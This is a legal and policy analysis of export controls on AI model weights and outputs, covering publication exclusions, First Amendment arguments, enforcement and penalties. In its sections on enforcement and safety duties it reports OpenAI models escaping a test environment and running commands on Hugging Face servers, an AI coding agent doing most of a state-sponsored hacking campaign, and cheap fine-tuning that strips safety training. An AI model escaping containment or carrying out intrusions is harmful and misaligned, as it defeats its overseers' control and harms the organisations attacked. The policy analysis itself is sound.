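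This is useful evidence, but the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and an incorrect schematic may not be "required" for making a missile. The institute also, understandably, kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot judge how close the cases were. Models have improved greatly since the tests, so the result is more likely to hold now.

Developers can reply that models learn mainly from public text, and that repeating public information is not an export of technical data. This is a good defense for many answers, but it is weaker when a model combines scattered facts into a working design that nobody has published. An answer also doesn't become public merely because anyone could have asked for it. The model writes it for one user, and both exclusions require the information to be available to the public.

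If a model's answer to a user in Beijing is controlled, the user is the recipient, but it is less clear who exported it. Just Security argues that the exporter must be the company that built and operates the model, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. The company could be liable even if the user tricked the model, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent. This reasoning works for closed models but is harder to apply when someone in Berlin runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because no one in the United States sends him the answer.

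The ITAR may go further. Its definition of a defense service includes helping a foreign person design or repair a defense article, and a separate clause covers supplying technical data. The first clause must therefore cover some help that involves no technical data. If a chatbot corrects a foreign engineer's missile design, the State Department could argue that the developer provided a defense service, even if the chatbot used only published information. The developer would answer that it supplied a general-purpose tool and did not know about the missile.

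None of this makes the weights themselves technical data. A general-purpose model is in a similar position to an engineer who knows enough to design a missile. She is not a defense article, and she does not export one by moving to France, though she may need permission before she helps a French company build a missile. The argument changes only if the weights retain particular controlled documents, as the Missouri contractor's weights might.

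The theory's main difficulty is that nobody could comply with it fully. A chatbot would have to decide within seconds whether an answer is controlled, when an expert may need hours to decide that about a single document. The decision can also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every question about aerospace, chips or advanced manufacturing would make the chatbot useless to many legitimate customers.

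Companies have more control over their own staff than over the public. An unreleased model may have few safeguards, and if a foreign employee in a US office gets controlled data from it, that counts as a deemed export. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. Under these plans, the company logs what employees ask, screens those with access and trains them in the rules. For public use, Just Security proposes that the government set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use information, and take into account what foreign models can already produce.

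## Publishing model weights: the exclusion and the First Amendment

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it no longer matters whether they are technology or software, because section 734.7 of the EAR excludes both when published. The developer does not need Commerce's permission to publish. To control published weights, the government would have to change that rule and defend the change in court, and it is unclear whether courts would treat weights as speech. The government would also have to explain what the control achieves when Chinese companies publish strong models of their own.

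### Four ways the weights can get out

The exclusion matters little while weights are classified as EAR99. It would matter more if Commerce listed them again and a company in San Francisco needed a license to send its new model's weights to any country.

| What happens | Are the weights published? |
|---|---|
| The company lets anyone download and share them | Yes |
| The company requires an approval form or a restrictive license | It depends on who can get the file and whether they may pass it on |
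| The company sends them to a partner in Brazil a week before release | Usually not |
| A thief posts them on a public website | Probably |

Weights that anyone can download without restriction clearly fall under section 734.7, which covers "unlimited distribution" in any form, including on public websites (eCFR). The company posting them does not have to notify BIS, although developers of some encryption code still must.

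If everyone who fills out an approval form receives the weights automatically, the arrangement resembles a subscription open to anyone who wants one, which the definition accepts. If the company reviews the applications and turns some people down, the weights are not available to the public. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls", and even an automatic form might fail that test. A university's summary is not law, but a cautious developer would leave out the form.

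Developers often release open models under licenses that forbid certain uses, as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) noted in comments to NTIA. A ban on using the model to design weapons doesn't restrict dissemination, so the weights probably still count as published if anyone may pass them on. But a ban on sharing the file with people in China does restrict dissemination, so a developer who adds one to be responsible could end up with more export obligations than a developer who adds no restrictions.

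Companies often transfer weights privately before a release. The company might send them early to a Brazilian hosting firm so that the model is running on launch day. The part of section 734.7 on material awaiting publication would not cover this transfer, because a hosting firm is not a co-author, an editor, a conference organizer or a researcher doing fundamental research. A professor in São Paulo co-writing a paper with the company's staff would have a better claim to receive the weights.

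Stolen weights are harder to classify. Under the definition, a file is published when someone makes it available to the public without restrictions, and the owner's consent is not required. A thief who posts the weights on an open file-sharing site therefore publishes them, and a researcher in Ohio could then send a copy to Berlin without a license. Commerce could argue that restrictions remain because the owner still forbids sharing, but the literal reading seems better, since those restrictions would have little to do with how the public got the file.

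The thief would still be liable, because copying the weights from California to a computer abroad before posting them would be an unlicensed export, and trade-secret law would also apply. If the thief sold the file privately or shared it in a closed forum, it would not be published. A leak can also follow a restricted release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

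### How control ends overnight

The EAR apply to an export only if the item is subject to the regulations when the export takes place. On Monday, the San Francisco company needs a license to email its weights to Toronto. If it posts them publicly on Tuesday, it can email the same file to Toronto on Wednesday without a license or any official decision, because the published weights are no longer subject to the EAR.

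Tuesday's upload is the awkward step because it sends an unpublished file to people all over the world. Commerce once answered a similar question about a scientist who wanted to send a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal. She did not need a license because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question" (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*). By the same reasoning, an upload that publishes weights is not a controlled export. Commerce would have some room to disagree, because it was discussing a research paper and called its answers "only illustrative" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, 2001).

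Under the June 2026 order, Anthropic needed a license before it could let a student in Norway use Fable. Yet by this reasoning, it could arguably have posted Fable's weights publicly without one, because publication would have taken them outside the regulations that the order relied on. Commerce would surely have objected, but the real obstacle was Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping the weights secret.

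Publication is also hard to undo. If the San Francisco company deletes the file on Friday, other people still have copies. Section 734.7 covers whatever "has been made available to the public", so the weights arguably stay published permanently.

### A rule like the one for gun files

Commerce could close this route by adding a paragraph on weights to section 734.7, as it did for gun files in section 734.7(c). It would also need to add an entry with a license requirement to the Commerce Control List, and it should state that posting the weights counts as an export, as its 1996 encryption rules did for encryption software. ECRA would let it make these changes without first taking public comments.

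The paragraph on weights would be difficult to draft. The gun paragraph covers only files that are ready for a machine to use. If the paragraph on weights had the same limit, a developer could avoid it by posting the model in two halves, or by posting only the numerical differences between its new model and an older public one, which users could then add to the older model. BIS could use broader wording to cover these methods, but that would also cover more files from ordinary research.

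The main thing such a rule could do is stop a law-abiding American company from openly releasing a powerful model. It would do much less about a leak, because American websites and researchers would have to stop sharing the file but copies would still spread abroad. It would not normally apply to a model that a foreign company trains and posts abroad, unless BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to such models, as it did for closed weights in 2025.

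The courts have not decided whether the gun paragraph is constitutional, so Commerce could use it as a drafting template but not as legal precedent. If Commerce wrote a similar paragraph for model weights, the first developer stopped from publishing would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

### The positions on weights as speech

This argument began before Commerce had written any rule on weights. In March 2024, CDT, Mozilla and other groups warned the department that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, relying on the encryption cases. Rozenshtein replied that there is no general right to distribute weights, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other but use weights to run machines.

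Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that it does protect the algorithms people write to train and run models. The paper was later retitled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), and its publisher calls the analysis a starting point in a summary of that version. Paradis (2024), a lawyer, makes the fullest argument for protecting weights, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*.

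EFF also relied on the encryption cases when it criticized the June 2026 order, but it accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way.

| | Can people read weights? | Does their function defeat protection? | What must the government show? |
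|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | No | Usually | Little, unless the release is itself a protest or users need the weights |
| Mark and Scher | No, but they can read the algorithms | Largely | An important interest, or a compelling one if the rule targets content |
| CDT | Only with software | No | Strong safeguards for any licensing system |
| EFF | Not addressed | No | Clear, fair and evenhanded rules |
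| Paradis | No, but it does not matter | No | A compelling interest and a narrow rule |
| Vagle | Left open | Left open | Speech protections in any licensing system |

### Whether anyone can read them

Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with a list of its weights. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot interpret the weights without running the model or analyzing it with other software. He, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes weights either. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct, because people do not communicate through them.

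CDT concedes that people cannot read weights directly but argues that they can "read" them with the software that runs the model. It also argues that weights may be more expressive than encryption code because they reflect a vast amount of human language and imagery. Paradis points out that nobody can read the marks on a CD or the raw file of a digital photograph, yet the First Amendment protects music and pictures. He also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a curated compilation of other people's speech can be expressive. A developer chooses the training text, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC.

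The comparison with a CD is not very convincing, because a CD plays the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote and can give the opposite opinion in response to a different prompt. Paradis accepts that models do not convey distinct ideas as a sentence does, but says the Supreme Court has never required this. His point about curation is stronger, though it works better for a model built to express a viewpoint than for one trained on nearly everything its developer could collect.

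Researchers can also use weights to make a scientific point. Mark and Scher mention an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in unrelated conversations. Suppose a university team gets a similar result and posts the altered weights so that others can check it. The weights are then evidence for a claim, much like a dataset. Rozenshtein would answer that even if the law protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run models. That is less true of the team's weights than of a commercial chatbot's. In its 2026 ruling on gun files, the Third Circuit told courts to look at how and why people use the particular code. Under that test, the team might win protection that a chatbot company would not.

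The encryption cases do not settle the First Amendment question, and both sides sometimes cite them too confidently. CDT says the *Junger* court found that the government had not justified its controls, but the judges sent that question back to the trial court. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel took no position on whether object code is protected.

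### Whether function defeats protection

The government would argue that it restricts weights because of what they do. Courts have often accepted this argument for software, and Mark and Scher collect examples. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit wrote that a law against tools for breaking copy protection might make some expression in code harder but did not target that expression.

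Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas even though its elevator shafts are purely functional. They admit that the comparison is limited, because a language model's function is itself expressive. A chatbot produces text, whereas encryption software scrambles messages and a gun file guides a milling machine. If officials restrict a model because of what it might write, they are arguably regulating content.

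The First Amendment analysis therefore depends largely on the danger that officials have in mind. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, it sends other computers commands that no human needs to read, so a rule aimed at that ability looks like a rule about a tool. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, by contrast, produces text for a person to read. Mark and Scher treat such instructions as speech, though they think the government could still restrict them.

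Scholars also disagree about whether a model's answers are protected speech. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that the answers express the thoughts of neither the developer nor the user, but that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak. Barthold, in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), considers the answers speech and thinks that letting the government decide what AI may say would be worse than treating them that way.

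Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because it comes as object code. But he argues that most users reach models through the cloud and so do not need the weights. That argument is weak for users who have to run a model offline or retrain it, though it holds for someone who only wants help with an email.

Commerce classified model weights as technology, which the EAR define as information, and that could weaken its position in court. A developer could argue that it is inconsistent for Commerce to control weights as information and then treat them as only a machine component when the developer wants to publish them. This argument would help the developer but wouldn't decide the case, because the Third Circuit's comparison of gun code to navigational charts suggests that a file can be full of information and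 still be a tool.

### How hard the government would have to work

If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict them. If they are speech, a court will normally apply one of two tests. Intermediate scrutiny, essentially the *O'Brien* test that the judge used in *Karn*, requires an important government interest. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. A ban on a particular publication is even harder to defend, because it must meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

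Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expected courts to apply at most intermediate scrutiny to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made it hard to release the weights of hazardous models. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models, though he notes that the government sometimes wins such cases when national security is at stake.

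Mark and Scher think a licensing rule might survive either test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because that law covered help given to particular groups and did not cover independent advocacy, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with anyone in particular.

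A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that covered commercial models with specific, tested abilities such as breaking into networks. A rule based only on size would be easier to challenge. CDT objected in 2024 that the amount of computation used in training does not clearly correspond to any particular risk, and the threshold in ECCN 4E091 had this weakness. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued more broadly that the First Amendment limits government restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them.

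An advantage of Vagle's approach is that nobody has to predict how judges will answer these questions. For a licensing system, CDT recommends objective criteria and safeguards like those in *Freedman*, including a deadline for officials. Mark and Scher largely agree, although they note that a content-neutral system may not need these procedures. Export licensing falls well short of these recommendations, because ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no test that a model could pass. EFF calls controls imposed in this way "especially suspect".

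The deadline would be the hardest safeguard to apply to weights. If officials miss it, the developer can post the weights, and no later order will recover them. With a film, a court can still stop later screenings after the censor misses the deadline. The government would therefore have to persuade a judge before the deadline, perhaps with classified evidence about a model that it had tested for only a few weeks. Even so, the safeguards would burden the government fairly little if courts later decided that weights are not speech, and without them it could lose the whole system if courts decided that weights are speech.

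### The hydrogen bomb article

Congress has made a whole subject secret once, in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, an idea known as "born secret". The restriction applies even if officials have not classified the particular document and the author has never worked for the government.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive*. According to Mark and Scher, he reasoned that free speech could not cover information destructive enough to end free speech and endanger life. A newspaper then published a letter containing the relevant information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the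 decision does not bind other judges.

Congress could pass a similar law for the most dangerous weights or training methods. This could avoid the problem with section 734.7, which excludes only unclassified technology and software. The President could not easily do this alone, because the ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and that usually doesn't include a private company's weights.

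Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy rules for AI research as the most suspect kind of prior restraint. In September 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated the kind of destruction that would justify one. The government now has more evidence, including a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) describes how a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and a judge would find it hard to compare them with a thermonuclear weapon.

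The case for secrecy is in one respect stronger for weights than it was for the magazine article. A reader of the article would still have needed nuclear material and a weapons program, while someone who downloads weights needs only enough computers to run them. Weights also look less like speech than an article does.

However, secrecy works only while rivals cannot find or publish the same thing. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get in sufficient quantity. Secrecy protects American AI developers less, because their Chinese rivals can train strong models and have chosen to give many of them away.

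### What Kimi K3 can do

On July 16, 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled the release of its full weights for no later than July 27. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities on July 23. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
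|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The 41 tasks come from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32 percent overall, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack.

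The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3's overall score is also rather uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20. The experiment used OpenAI's paid service, so developers who sell fine-tuning of closed models have a similar problem.

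These results support keeping the best closed weights secure, because K3 could not do what the leading models did in half of the browser tasks. They give much less support to a ban on publishing American models. Banning publication of a model no better than K3 would not hinder foreign attackers, who could download K3 instead. If the model matched the best closed ones, a ban would deny attackers something valuable, but perhaps only for the months until a foreign developer caught up. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to models clearly stronger than the best foreign open model, and BIS would have to keep raising the threshold.

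A ban could also help Chinese developers. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would push other countries toward Chinese models without slowing China. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. The trend is hard to dismiss, even though OpenRouter is only one service and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from American developers.

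The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the June order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the release as a response to it. The order may have shaped the marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand.

By the summer of 2026, some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Tech Policy Press also opposes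 a ban, but would hold open models to the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

Export law is the wrong tool for keeping Chinese models out of the United States, because the EAR regulate exports and an American who downloads Moonshot's K3 is importing a file. Sanctions could forbid dealings with Moonshot, but the exception for "informational materials" in the emergency powers law might protect published weights.

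### Rules in Europe and China

The United States would find it hard to get other governments to control published weights. General notes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list exempt technology and software "in the public domain", and the European Union and the United Kingdom have the same notes in their own lists. The definition of that term closely resembles section 734.7. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a British guide for universities, quotes it as covering whatever someone has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ordinary copyright does not count as a restriction.

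HEECA warns researchers that intending to publish does not exempt their work, and that exporting controlled technology before publication may break the law. If Britain added model weights to its control list, a London developer could violate the rules by sending them to a foreign partner the day before releasing them publicly.

Wassenaar members, which include Russia but not China, decide by consensus. The United States could restrict publication on its own, as it has with computer files for making guns, but a company in Paris could then publish a model that its competitor in San Francisco could not.

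China's best-known AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public in China. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer one, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 large models filed by the end of 2025. China also requires export licenses for some AI techniques, and in 2020 it added personalized recommendation technology, the kind TikTok uses, to the list. Beijing could probably use that list to restrict the release of powerful weights, but Chinese companies have kept publishing theirs. If Beijing did restrict releases, American limits on publication would become much more useful.

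Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Gomes suggests building checks into the chips, though he acknowledges that older chips without them would remain in use.

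Even this chokepoint does little to stop someone from running a single copy of a model. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and would fit in the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. The control that BIS introduced in November 2026 applies only to data centers that provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more. It can limit how many copies those companies run and how quickly they train the next model, but a much smaller data center could run K3.

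## What each classification would require, and how it would be enforced

A fictional AI company in Boston earns $2 billion a year and has just trained a closed model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, that is very good at finding flaws in software. One of its engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. A subsidiary in Finland runs the model from its own copy of the weights. Customers in 60 countries use the model through an API, and the company plans to publish the weights in six months. Any of these arrangements could be free of controls, need a license or be a crime, depending on how the government classifies the weights.

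### One company under four regimes

If the State Department listed the weights as a munition, the company would have to register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which administers the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR, 2026). The engineer would need State's approval before opening the file in Boston, and the Finnish subsidiary would need it before receiving a copy. The ITAR do not prescribe a kind of data center, but State can attach conditions to a license, and the company violates the rules if a foreign employee gets access without a license.

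State enforces this even when the employees come from countries not generally seen as threats. In a case described by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a manufacturer settled 24 violations for $3 million after employees from Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru received tools and wax patterns used to cast turbine blades. The manufacturer had reported the violations itself, and State let it spend $1 million of the penalty on better compliance.

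Offering the API to foreign customers would also require approval, because helping them use a defense article is a defense service. The open release would need approval too, which the State Department would be very unlikely to grant for an item it had just listed as providing a critical military advantage.

Commerce could instead write a new entry like ECCN 4E091. BIS would then decide license applications, with the State, Defense and Energy departments reviewing them, and the company could read the rules in advance. If Commerce copied its 2025 rule, the engineer could keep working without a license, and the subsidiary could keep its copy if its data center met that rule's security conditions. API customers would see no change. The company could publish the weights as planned unless Commerce amended section 734.7.

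A company-specific letter would be much less predictable, because BIS can send one without public comment or other departments' agreement. In June 2026 Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If the Boston company received the same letter, its engineer would lose access that evening. The company would also have to find out which of its API customers are foreign and cut them off. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality.

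The company could still argue, as Anthropic could have with Fable, that publishing the weights needs no license. A cautious lawyer would advise against testing that argument while Commerce was threatening prosecution.

Once the company has published the weights, it needs no export license for them and has no duty under the EAR to protect them. It also can no longer withdraw the model. It can still sell access through its API, though sanctions law limits dealings with places such as Iran.

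| | Munition | Listed dual-use item, on the 2025 terms | Letter like the one to Anthropic | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State | BIS, with three departments reviewing applications | BIS issues the letter; three departments review applications | The company |
| Engineer in Boston | License | No license | License | No license |
| Copy in Finland | License | License exception, if the data center qualifies | License for any new transfer | No license |
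| Security for the weights | Conditions set case by case | Detailed conditions for storage abroad | Whatever Commerce and the company negotiate | None |
| Export records | Five years | Five years | Five years | None under the EAR |
| Foreign API customers | Probably need approval | Unrestricted | License | Unrestricted |
| Open release | Approval in advance | No license | Arguably no license, but a serious legal risk | Already done |

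### Penalties

ECRA and the Arms Export Control Act set the same maximum criminal penalties, but the maximum civil penalty is more than three times as high for munitions. The figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* and, for munitions, the State Department and the Arms Export Control Act.

| Maximum for each violation | ECRA | Arms Export Control Act |
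|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prison | 20 years | 20 years |
| Civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

The civil penalty amounts date from January 2025. Agencies normally raise them every year for inflation, but a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the old figures. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists both Commerce's export penalties and State's ITAR penalties among those affected.

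Showing the weights to an engineer involves no sale, so the fixed amounts would apply. If the company let ten foreign engineers open the file without the required license, and each release counted as one violation, it could owe up to $3.7 million under ECRA or $12.7 million under the munitions law. If it sold the weights to a Brazilian customer for $50 million, again without the required license, the maximum under either statute would be $100 million.

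The fixed penalties can far exceed what a company earns from an API. A thousand foreign subscribers paying $20 a month each could expose it to about $374 million in penalties. Commerce would first have to establish that access is an export and that each subscriber is a separate violation, but a company deciding at short notice whether to obey a letter has to consider that risk.

Prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, but a civil penalty does not require intent. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which a company with customers in 60 countries might fear more than a fine. For someone convicted of certain crimes, the denial can last up to ten years, according to PolicyRisk, a site that reproduces and summarizes federal statutes.

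### Getting a court to review the decision

The Boston company would have trouble challenging its classification. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of a defense article, and Philip Karn lost on that ground in 1996. ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which is why the states that sued over gun files lost.

The company could still bring constitutional claims, and its best one would probably concern its planned publication. It could also argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its statutory authority. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, combined this kind of argument with the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing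 and Shutting AI Down*, considers the major questions argument Legion's most consequential, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

The company would have more protection if the government accused it of a violation, though few companies would risk prosecution to get a hearing. Under ECRA, Commerce can impose a civil penalty only after notice and a formal agency hearing. In a criminal case, the government would have to persuade a jury that the company willfully broke the law. Judges have also been uneasy about secret classifications at that stage. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit reversed a conviction for trying to export rifle scopes and sharply criticized the government for relying on an unpublished designation and claiming that no court could examine it.

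HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the government may work better than suing it, since Anthropic never sued and had its models back within three weeks. That is probably good advice for a single company, but when companies follow it, Commerce can keep using a doubtful legal theory without defending it in court.

### Whether Commerce could enforce the rules

BIS can punish large companies when there is a shipment to trace. In early 2026 it reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which had illegally exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to extra license requirements. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes David Peters, the head of BIS enforcement, calling the penalty a statutory maximum, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million. Applied Materials also had to accept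 two annual audits and continued training, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, is a closer comparison for model weights. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on it for exporting technology to listed companies, so the bureau can enforce controls on intangible products, at least when it can identify the customer. Peters still thought the maximum fines were too low to deter violations.

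Funding also limits enforcement. BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reported in July. By then, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, described as the longest gap since 2008. The gap probably reflects policy more than a shortage of staff. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement.

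Extra inspectors could visit the Finnish data center and check who has access to the Boston company's weights, but R Street Institute points out that an API gives them nothing comparable to inspect. Export officers usually confirm that an item is where it should be by checking serial numbers and visiting storage sites, whereas a customer of a hosted model has only an account.

Chinese developers have reportedly taken advantage of this. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on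 an industrial scale and that it had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he was right, Moonshot got around both chip controls and Anthropic's access rules.

Commerce also needs people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, a job it leaves to CAISI. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and estimates that its British counterpart spends ten times as much. Even so, CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers. That record suggests it could check a specific complaint about one model, but it would have much more trouble testing every new version of every leading model as a condition of export.

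### Safety duties an export license can carry

A license requirement lets the government negotiate safeguards in exchange for permission to export. In 2025 BIS offered companies an exception if they protected weights stored abroad. It could likewise grant a license on condition that a developer verify its customers, limit suspicious queries or let officials test the model first. Anthropic's promises before Commerce lifted the June order were close to such conditions.

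In principle, these conditions concern only foreign access. But a leading developer can hardly operate without foreign engineers and customers, so it would probably accept conditions that also change how it treats Americans. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocks the same requests for users in the United States as for users abroad.

Export law does not apply if an American in Denver uses the Boston company's model to break into a local hospital's network, because the user is not a foreign person and nothing has left the country. A *Just Security* article on open models likewise objects that export controls "do little to address domestic misuse". Ordinary criminal law covers the break-in, but only after it happens.

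Export law also does not require a company to keep control of a model during its own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Stout recounts that the models used several previously unknown flaws and ran commands on the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If OpenAI had needed a license for its foreign staff, a license condition might have required better isolation, but an identical test run entirely by Americans would have needed no license.

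Once a model's weights are published, the government no longer has a license to which it can attach conditions. Maldonado concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that any required evaluation of an open-weight model must therefore come before release. Section 734.7 makes it hard for export officials to require one.

Controls can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. To learn whether its model gives dangerous biological advice, a developer needs experts to read the answers. If some answers are controlled technology, a foreign biologist on the testing team may need a license to see them. The June order similarly interrupted the British government's evaluation of Anthropic's models.

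### Is export law worth using for safety?

For a safety official, the main advantage of export law is that it already exists. Commerce used it to restrict two models within hours, with serious penalties for violations, when no other federal law offered an obvious way to do so. Anthropic objected to how Commerce acted but agreed that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group that strongly criticized the June order, accepts that another administration might have done much the same.

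Delay can be valuable too. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called the shutdown reckless but conceded that an export control can provide "friction and time" (*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). If only one company offers a dangerous ability, a few weeks may be enough for hospitals and banks to repair the flaws that ability could be used to exploit.

Krikorian mainly objects that defenders need the same models to make those repairs. Mozilla had early access to a preview of Mythos, and a single release of its Firefox browser included fixes for 271 bugs the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had patches. These figures support keeping the model available to people who maintain software. They also show that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so wider access might help attackers sooner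 than it helps defenders.

Stout argues more broadly against the controls. He cites a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China, which found that the rule reduced imports of the targeted goods at first but led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. He would rather have developers police their APIs, because they can see payments, connections and patterns of queries long before a regulator can. This is persuasive for distillation, but policing APIs does not help once somebody has stolen the weights. Security conditions like those in the 2025 rule would be more useful against theft.

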